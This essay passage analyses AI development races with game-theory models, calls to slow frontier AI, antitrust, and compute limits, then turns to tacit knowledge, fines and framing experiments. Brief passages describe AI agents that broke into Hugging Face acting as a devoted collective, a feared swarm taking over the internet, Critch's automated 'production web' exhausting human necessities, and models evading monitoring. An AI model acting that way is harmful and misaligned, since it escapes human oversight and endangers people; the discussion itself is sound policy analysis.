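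One change to the race model is enough to produce the valley. Suppose that safety research makes shortcuts less dangerous, so that the winner causes a disaster with probability *k*(1 − *s*), where *k* starts at 1 and falls as the research improves. Lowering precautions by ε now costs a team only *k*ε/2. If *S* is the chance that the winner's AI is safe, the balance for two teams becomes

*Se*/µ = *k*/2, so *S* = *k*µ/(2*e*)

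As *k* falls, *S* falls with it, until the teams have no precautions left to drop. With µ and *e* at 1:

| Danger of a given shortcut (*k*) | Precautions taken | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 60% |
| 0.67 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% |

Research has to halve the danger before the risk returns to its original level. If a rule had held precautions at 50%, the first 20% improvement would have cut the risk to 40%. The effect is this strong because teams in the model can trade precautions for speed without limit. Laws and customers might prevent that in practice, but the result is still a reason to doubt that safety research alone will help much in a close race.

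### Which game are the developers in?

The answer depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose two developers can each race or wait. If both wait, AI arrives safely, but the delay costs 5% of its value. If either races, there is a disaster with probability *d*. A lone racer always wins, two developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win, and losing is half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5). The payoffs to the first developer are:

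| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.71 | 0.5(1 − *d*) |
| **Race** | 1 − *d* | 0.75(1 − *d*) |

Racing is always the better choice against a developer who races, but against one who waits, it's better only if *d* is below about 29%. Both developers prefer waiting together to racing together only if *d* is above 5%.

| Chance of disaster | Game | What would help |
|---|---|---|
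| Below 5% | No dilemma, since both do best if both race | Better evidence, if the estimate is wrong |
| 5% to 29% | Prisoner's dilemma | Inspections and penalties |
| Above 29% | Stag hunt | Assurance that the other will wait |

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which implies that the risk is in the bottom row. Someone who puts the risk at 15% can agree that racing is a disaster for everyone and still expect promises to fail.

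The developers may also disagree about *d*. If one believes it is 2% and the other 40%, the first sees no dilemma and will race whatever the other promises. The second would wait if the first did too, but it can see that the first won't, so it also races. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer determines how fast the rest move. Assurance contracts and goodwill don't solve this problem, but test results might.

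Whether mutual care is stable also depends on the size of the shortcut available. If two teams in the race model, with µ and *e* at 1, can choose only between full precautions and half, two careful teams get 0.50 each. A team that cuts its precautions in half against a careful rival gets 0.44, because it wins more often but fails half the time it wins. This is a stag hunt, and mutual care is stable. If the choice is instead between full precautions and 82%, the team that cuts gets 0.54, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement against large cuts in precautions might therefore need little enforcement, while the small cuts that begin the decline in safety need monitoring.

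### Objections to the race framing

Some people think "race" is the wrong word. A race has a finish line, and the 2013 model gives the whole prize to whoever crosses it first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have historically gained more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it. If that holds for AI, developers lose little by coming second, *e* is small, and the model predicts a safe outcome. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones quickly, which gives this view some support. The argument is weaker if AI starts improving itself, as some people expect, because a lead of a few months might then be worth much more.

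In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a different objection, warning that talk of a race is dangerous even if there isn't one, because it encourages people to cut corners and makes cooperation look naive. In the game above with *d* at 40%, waiting is worthwhile if the other developer is more than 57% likely to wait. Rhetoric that lowers a developer's estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 50% is therefore enough to start a race.

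Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that there is a race to the bottom but denies that it is inevitable, because regulation can change what the market rewards. This seems compatible with the models. A payoff table takes incentives as given, and people who use one too freely can forget that a legislature can change them.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In a 2021 essay, "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", the AI researcher Andrew Critch discusses "robust agent-agnostic processes". One can describe such a process by its roles without saying who fills them. The process continues if one participant leaves or starts to behave better, because somebody else takes over the role.

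His main example is a "production web", in which companies hand their management and then their engineering to AI systems. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and lose business to the automated ones. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for any board or regulator to follow, and eventually use up things people need to live, such as clean water and air. This can happen without anyone building an AI with the goal of harming people. Critch concludes that making each system serve its owner isn't enough, and that people must also study and control how the systems interact.

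Paul Christiano replied that something else must have gone wrong in this story. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, so AI systems that really served them would warn them and help them coordinate. This is a fair objection to the ending, but it is less convincing about the early stages, when each owner may understand the problem but be unable to stop alone.

In the race model, how much one participant matters depends on the number of teams. With µ and *e* again set to 1, if one team always takes full precautions and the others respond as best they can, the risk drops from 50% to 12% with two teams. With five, it drops only from 80% to 75%, and the careful team wins about one race in 5,000. Critch's description therefore fits a crowded field much better than a contest between two firms.

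*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to how developers train AI. In its hypothetical example, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to get their users a table, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Every system does what its designers asked, but the evening ends with empty tables in restaurants that are officially full.

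They blame three assumptions behind most machine learning: that the world does not react to the system, that the world stays the same after training, and that other agents can be treated as part of the environment. In the usual mathematics, a fixed function *P* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the system's action. Once developers release the system, people, institutions and other programs adjust to it, so *P* comes to depend on the system's strategy. The harder the system exploits a pattern in past data, the sooner others change their behaviour and the pattern disappears. This is Goodhart's original observation about statistical regularities, applied to an AI system instead of a central bank.

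A society of such agents may have several equilibria, and Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which it selects good ones. They want developers to test systems against opponents that adapt, and to treat institutions as part of the design. They argue convincingly that good individual behaviour doesn't guarantee a good collective result. For example, teams of Claude agents did worse on ethics than single agents. The claim in the title is harder to accept as it stands. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, Mythos 5 reached truces far more often than older models, so cooperation may improve as models improve, even though nobody has rebuilt the field along these lines.

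### The call to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the statement and what followed. The statement is good evidence that the developers face some kind of dilemma, but it doesn't show whether that dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because both involve pressure not to stop alone.

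On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive publicly raised the same concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

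By that evening the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, adds Microsoft's Satya Nadella to the list and notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it profits from the race much as the owners of prestigious journals profit from researchers who can't leave. (That doesn't make Huang wrong, and Parekh agrees with him.)

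If the developers were in a stag hunt, these statements might have been almost enough for them to cooperate, because each had heard the others say publicly, on the same day, that they would. But the statements set no pace or date, so no developer could break them, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have had good reason to make them.

Costly actions are better evidence, and so far they have been small. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, tries to estimate what this and Amodei's other new proposals would achieve:

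| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| The law imposes a wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

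The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the second row assumes that Anthropic keeps up the practice throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and would like the legal wait to be longer. A leading company can use its lead to absorb delays of this size, as the leader does in the race model. The figures show that Anthropic will accept some delay for safety, but not what it would do if a rival were two weeks behind.

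### A race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out Amodei's theory of how one company can improve the others. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In the terms of the race model, a safety practice that attracts recruits makes up for some of the speed a company loses by adopting it.

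Amodei admits that his method works best for the company in front, but that being in front also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that if Anthropic's example induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and the best practices are still inadequate, AI development speeds up without becoming safe enough. He also suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. The first objection is strong if the required level of safety is high. For more ordinary risks, where copying a rival's safeguard solves most of the problem, Amodei's approach could work well.

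### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to take part in the companies' discussions. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that the work could begin without an antitrust exemption.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the exchange of 12 September was part of an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they object to firms that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

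Antitrust law deliberately keeps sellers in a prisoner's dilemma. Two shops would both earn more if neither cut its prices, but their customers are better off because both do. The shops' collective action failure is good for everyone else, as it is when mafia bosses cannot trust one another. A slowdown in AI would also deprive subscribers of something, but they would be among the victims of a disaster. If the risk of disaster is negligible, the arrangement the plaintiffs describe is a cartel. If the risk is 20%, competition is harming the customers it is supposed to protect, and telling each company to slow down alone means telling it to act against its own interest.

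The companies are poorly placed to decide which of these is true. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. This is a good reason not to let the companies settle the terms in private, though it doesn't prove that the worry about AI is insincere.

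A narrow waiver might not achieve much, because in a prisoner's dilemma the companies would need a way to punish whoever broke the agreement, and a waiver for talking doesn't provide one. A law would bind everyone and need no private deal, but President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and instead signed an accord with six AI companies at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it is voluntary and creates no binding rules, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves". The accord may make precautions easier to see, which would help in a stag hunt, but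 it leaves the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma almost unchanged.

### What should a limit measure?

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more definite proposal, that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. This resembles disarmament in small steps, with a check after each one.

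In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomes the idea but considers loss a poor basis for a limit, for reasons that amount to Goodhart's law. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the details. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

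A company could also, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A company that obeyed the limit honestly would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable a model is overall after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. But any set of measures will constrain some companies sooner than others, so companies would have to bargain over which measures to use, as the mackerel states did over their shares.

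Both companies published their loss curves along with their arguments. In the race model, this is the dangerous kind of openness, because rivals learn how close they are. But common limits are impossible without it, so the risk is probably worth taking if limits follow. If they don't, the companies will have learned more about each other's progress without learning what precautions the other takes. The plan's evaluators inside the companies are more useful here, because their job is to check precautions.

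### Beyond the American companies

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about China. Amodei hopes to make the risks very small but rejects a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. His plan is roughly a reciprocator's strategy. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the offer of a deal is serious, and negotiate. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

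Such a deal would need inspections. Many proposals rely on counting computer chips, which assumes that only very large data centres can train dangerous models. Kaplan's paper casts some doubt on this assumption. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites its disclosure that most of Anthropic's recent models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and fears that computers too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that the figure covers only most of the models, and that the strongest may have used more. If the fear is justified, inspectors would have to monitor many more sites, and more teams could join the race.

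## What is gained and lost when tacit social knowledge is made explicit

AI companies that want to limit one another have to write down what they will measure and who will check it. Most groups need much less. A team planning a surprise party for its coach doesn't need to define a unilateralist situation, because everyone already knows not to tell him.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use without stating it and often cannot state in full. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend in a crowd without being able to say how. In an earlier book, Polanyi worked out that cyclists stay upright by turning towards the side they are falling to, more sharply the further they lean and the slower they ride. Nobody learns to ride from this rule, and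 most good cyclists have never heard of it.

The political scientist James C. Scott studied what happens when officials replace such knowledge with a simplified picture they can manage. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) opens with German foresters who, from the late eighteenth century, planned their forests around timber yield. They cleared mixed woodland and planted a single species, often spruce, in straight rows. The first generation of trees did well, but the second grew poorly. The foresters had removed plants, insects and dead wood that helped keep the soil fertile, none of which appeared in their tables. Scott did not object to simplification as such, since a state without lists of residents cannot vaccinate them. He thought the worst disasters also required overconfident planners, a state able to impose their plans, and a population too weak to resist.

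The unilateralist's curse similarly reduces the surprise party to the number of players, the value of telling the coach, and the size of each player's error.

### What a formula adds

Most people know they should not spoil a group's plan, but not how careful they need to be. Suppose each guest invited to a coach's surprise party has a 2% chance of letting the secret slip. The coach then has about a 10% chance of finding out if there are five guests, and about a 64% chance if there are fifty. To get the risk back down to 10% with fifty guests, each guest's chance of slipping would have to fall to about 0.2%. Few hosts would guess this, but it follows from multiplying together the chances that each guest keeps quiet.

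The multiplication assumes that the slips are independent, and because the assumption is explicit, somebody can check it. If the fifty guests are 25 couples who always slip together, the risk is 40%.

A model can also help people distinguish error from selfishness, which they tend to blame in the same way. A scientist who sincerely believes that a dangerous discovery is safe to publish should be just as happy for a colleague to publish it, but a scientist who wants the credit would not be.

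Finally, a formula can be useful where no custom exists. No human committee has ever consisted of copies of one person, so managers have no experience to draw on when deciding how far to trust a thousand copies of an AI agent that agree. Li and Hai measured the average correlation between repeated runs of one model, and at that level any number of runs is equivalent to at most about 1.2 independent opinions.

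### What a model leaves out

Somebody has to decide who belongs to the group before the calculation can start. In Ellsberg's case, counting the American public instead of officials with security clearance could reverse the advice.

Anyone applying the model also has to decide what the group's members want. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* thinks the curse fits this movement better than it fits most groups, because a similar idea of the common good attracted most of its members. But the commenter adds that such a group pressures its members to assume that everyone is acting in good faith. A member who doubts that the model applies may therefore have to question a colleague's motives in public, which few people like doing.

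The simplest models also leave out trust and reputation. A favour between two colleagues may have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but colleagues meet again, so they usually do better by returning favours. Someone who learned only the one-round version of the dilemma would be worse at dealing with colleagues than someone who knew no game theory.

Someone using the model can repair these omissions by adding players, motives or further rounds, but it is harder to undo the effects of a rule that changes how people see one another.

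### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten nurseries in Haifa for twenty weeks. The nurseries closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when a parent was late. The contract gave the closing time but no penalty for lateness. After four weeks, six of the nurseries, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

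| Average number of late pickups a week | Six nurseries with the fine | Four nurseries without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. In the usual retelling, the fine turned a duty to the teacher into a service that parents could buy. But parents who felt they had paid for the teacher's extra time had paid the owner, and the teacher got nothing.

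Gneezy and Rustichini's most fully developed explanation is about information. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose a parent would gain 30 shekels' worth of time by coming late, but sees a 10% chance that the nursery will eventually expel the child, which would cost the family 400 shekels. The expected cost is 40 shekels, so the parent comes on time. When the nursery announces a fine of 10 shekels, the parent infers that this is the worst that can happen and starts coming late. Cancelling the fine doesn't bring back the fear of something worse. On this account, the old arrangement worked partly because it was vague, and the nurseries lost that advantage by specifying a small penalty.

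The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by the economics site Econlib in 2005, complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the design in ten nurseries in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* and arranged for Rubinstein to be able to call the managers. Lateness rose again, most among families who were already often late, and it rose further after the fine ended. This answers part of the criticism, but the report is only a three-page draft, and it is not an independent replication because the same two researchers wrote it.

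The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result when it introduced penalties for late pickups at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96, according to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014). Parents had helped design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

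That last resort matters for the information account because French parents could see from it that a fine was not the worst that could happen. But the town made all these changes at once in every centre, so we can't tell from the figures which changes mattered or how much lateness would have fallen anyway. Lateness was also rarer there to begin with, at about 0.6% of pickups, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa.

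In online surveys, people asked to imagine the nursery say that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. This is weak evidence against the field studies, since the parents in Haifa might have said the same.

Payments can backfire too. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) cites a finding that Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes without an offer of compensation. Economists call it crowding out when an outside incentive weakens the motives people already had. The French result suggests that crowding out depends on how the incentive is designed and explained.

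### Changing the name of the game

A name can also make a norm explicit by showing people what kind of situation they are in. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, called the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others. They also asked people who knew the players to predict who would cooperate.

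The name had a much larger effect than the predictors expected, while the players' reputations did not predict who cooperated and who defected. Tacit knowledge failed here because the predictors, though they knew the players, underestimated how much the situation would matter.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) collects this and later experiments. The table shows the experiments that compared the name "Community" with a financial name.

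| Year | Participants | Game | Difference in cooperation under "Community" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 48 | Prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | +34.6 points |
| 2009 | 93 | Shared fund, groups of four | −0.5 |
| 2012 | 448 | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | +18.5 |
| 2015 | 52 | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | −8.9 |
| 2020 | 204 | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | +10.7 |

The largest of these experiments found an effect about half the size of the original, and two of the five found none or a reversal. The 2023 paper adds a test with 188 people in Zurich. In groups of four, each person had 20 points and could put any number into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. People contributed more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game when they played ten rounds, but the name made no clear difference when they played once.

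Sometimes the friendlier name lowers contributions. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher average contributions in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game, in an experiment where some players contributed before others. The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), reports two studies and a narrower result. Contributions were lowest when the game had the Community name and the instructions called the first player a "first mover" instead of a "leader", mainly because those first players gave less.

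A name could work by changing what players want or what they expect others to do. Tore Ellingsen and co-authors tried to separate the two in their 2012 experiment. The effect disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the choice, and also when only one player had a choice to make. If the word "Community" made people kinder, it should have done so in these versions too, so the name seems to work by changing expectations.

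Expectations matter to players who dislike taking advantage of a cooperator, but not to purely selfish ones. If that dislike lowers the payoff from taking advantage of a cooperator by 1.5, it turns the standard payoffs into a stag hunt, as a fine of the same size would. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. A name that raises a player's estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 70% would therefore change the player's best choice from defecting to cooperating.

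The dictator game offers another test of the view that names affect choices through expectations. One player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so the divider doesn't need to predict what the other will do. *The power of moral words* (2019) lists five papers that failed to replicate an earlier finding that people divide the money differently when the instructions describe the choice as giving instead of taking. Those failures fit the view. But the same paper found that morally loaded words did change choices in an extreme version of the game, so strong enough language may also affect what people want.

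A model's name may also affect how people act. Someone who learns to see every shared task as a prisoner's dilemma may expect less help from others and so offer less. The experiments make this plausible, but their results are too mixed to show how large the effect would be.

### Citing the curse to stop people

A named model can also give its user an advantage in an argument. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people cite the curse "especially when they want to keep someone else from doing something" that might be harmful. "You are falling for the unilateralist's curse" sounds more authoritative than "I don't think you should do that", although the speaker may have no more evidence.

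The complaint seems fair about some uses of the curse, and the model can be used to challenge those uses. A person who cites the curse should be able to say who else could have acted, whether they considered doing so, and why their restraint is evidence of harm. Others can also reasonably ask whether that person applies the same standard to projects they like.

It should also apply to vetoes, because a moderator who deletes a colleague's announcement for being "unilateral" is also acting alone. An earlier LessWrong post made this point in its title, "The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse". Suppose that any of ten moderators can delete a forum post, and that each independently misjudges 5% of the good ones. Together they will delete about 40% of the good posts.

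None of this shows that the curse is wrong. But people who follow the principle of conformity defer to others, so the principle is especially useful to those who already have the support of a majority or an institution. Scott's account suggests that a misapplied model does the most harm when such people use it, because its use silences those who could point out what it omits.

People may already conform enough. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that ordinary conformity may be an unconscious correction for the curse. If so, it is a good example of tacit knowledge, because people follow the right rule without knowing the reason for it. Adding a conscious principle would then make them too cautious.

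Conformity is strong when people can observe the majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who heard everyone else in the room give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line gave the same answer about a third of the time. In many unilateralist situations, agents don't know what the others have decided, so they have no visible majority to conform to. A scientist with a secret discovery, for example, may not know that nineteen others have made it and kept quiet.

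Ordinary caution also doesn't adjust well to the size of the group. Someone whose usual level of caution is about right with one partner is too bold with three. Instinctive conformity probably makes the principle unnecessary in small groups whose members can see one another, but it is much less likely to do so among laboratories or governments that work in secret.

### Moloch as a culprit

Moloch is a more unusual kind of explicit model, since Alexander turned a pattern of incentives into a demon. This has the advantage of moving blame away from people who could not have done much better. On the polluted lake, a farmer who installs a filter alone loses $299 a month. Replacing that farmer with a nicer one would probably change nothing, and anger at individual farmers would leave the incentive in place. A widely known name also makes it easier to raise the problem in public without accusing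 anyone.

But people can mistake a name for an explanation. Saying that Moloch polluted the lake doesn't explain the pollution unless the speaker can also say what each farm would lose by stopping. Ngo's objection that coordination is simply difficult and normally absent is partly a response to this habit. The title *Moloch's Bargain* overstates the evidence in this way, because it suggests that competition caused a kind of dishonesty that Wei and colleagues also produced without a competitor.

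The name "Moloch" can also lead readers who know no other explanation to overlook ordinary remedies. Economists call the lake's problem an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it, and have standard ways to deal with it. A charge of 300 a month on every farm without a filter would make filters worthwhile. So would putting all thousand farms under a single owner, who would pay 300 for each filter and gain 1,000 from it. Either remedy could go wrong in practice.

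Blaming the structure can also excuse people who deserve blame. Suppose that a local council could impose the charge and lose little by it, but doesn't because some farmers are friends of the mayor. Unlike an individual farmer, the council could improve the outcome without losing a competition, so it deserves blame that the farmer does not. We can tell the two cases apart by asking what a particular person would lose by acting differently, but not by calling the problem Moloch.

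### A village forest and a government limit

Cardenas and colleagues ran an experiment in which a standard model and people's existing habits led to opposite conclusions about a rule. In 1998 they invited 112 people from three rural areas of Colombia to play a game. Most players knew the others in their group well, and the game was about a problem like one they faced at home, in which collecting firewood damages the forest and, with it, the water supply or the local fishing.

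Eight people played in each group. In each round, everyone chose privately how many months *x* (from 0 to 8) to spend collecting firewood, and spent the remaining months in paid work. If *T* is the group's total, each person's score was

(4/16,810) × [1372.8 − *T*²/2 + 97.2*x* − 1.6*x*² + 30(8 − *x*)]²

The first two terms in the square brackets represent water quality, the next two the firewood, and the last one wages. A little more firewood adds 67.2 − 3.2*x* to a person's bracket after lost wages, and takes away *T* through worse water. If everyone chooses the same number of months, *T* is 8*x*. A selfish player therefore stops when

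67.2 − 3.2*x* = 8*x*, so *x* = 6

The group as a whole should count the damage to all eight members, which is eight times as large:

67.2 − 3.2*x* = 64*x*, so *x* = 1

At one month each, everybody scores 645 a round. At six, the Nash equilibrium, everybody scores 155.

After at least eight rounds, five of the fourteen groups got a government rule that limited each person to one month. Enforcement was weak, as it often is in such places. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in each round, and lost 100 points for every month over the limit if caught. The expected penalty was only 6.25 points for each month over the limit, too little to make a selfish player obey. The standard model still predicts that the rule should help, by lowering the equilibrium from six months to five and raising the expected score to 268.

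At first it did. In the first round under the rule, the average fell below two months. But players learned that inspections were rare and that others were breaking the limit, and by the last three rounds the average was back to 4.1 months. One group went on obeying almost completely and scored 641. The other four did this:

| Average score per round | Model's prediction | Last three rounds, four groups |
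|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 155 | 373 |
| With the rule | 268 | 296 |

The model predicted behaviour under the rule almost correctly but was badly wrong about behaviour without it. Before the rule, the villagers in all five groups had collected firewood for about 4.3 months instead of six, at some personal sacrifice. The model did not account for this restraint, so it predicted that the rule would improve on a situation that did not exist. Under the rule, most of the groups began to behave as the model had wrongly assumed they already did.

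The harm is less certain than the table may suggest. The five groups scored higher over all nine rounds with the rule than before it (449 against 377), because they obeyed it at first. Their average fell from 403 just before the rule to 366 in the last three rounds, but a player at 4.1 months could expect to lose about 20 points a round in fines, which is roughly half of that drop. No group continued without a change, so restraint might have declined anyway, although it had been steady until then.

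The villagers' habits were also incomplete, since 373 is far below 645. The other nine groups got no rule but could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their average fell from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed there, and their score rose from 370 to 471. Without talking, players had no way to agree on a lower figure. The improvement fits Ostrom's finding that users often manage a commons better under rules they make themselves.

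An official could have found the mistake before introducing the limit by comparing the model's prediction of six months with what the villagers were already doing. When people depart from a model, the next step is to find out whether they do better or worse by their own standards than they would by following it. These villagers did more than twice as well, which is good evidence that the model had left out something they knew.

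In the two-box game that Lewis and colleagues used to study the curse, the same comparison favors the model over the players. If everyone in a group of fifty uses the threshold of about 77% that Baldava estimated for real players, the group finds the reward about 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. With the model's threshold of 97%, it would find the reward about 95% of the time. The players' habits here don't account for the size of the group.
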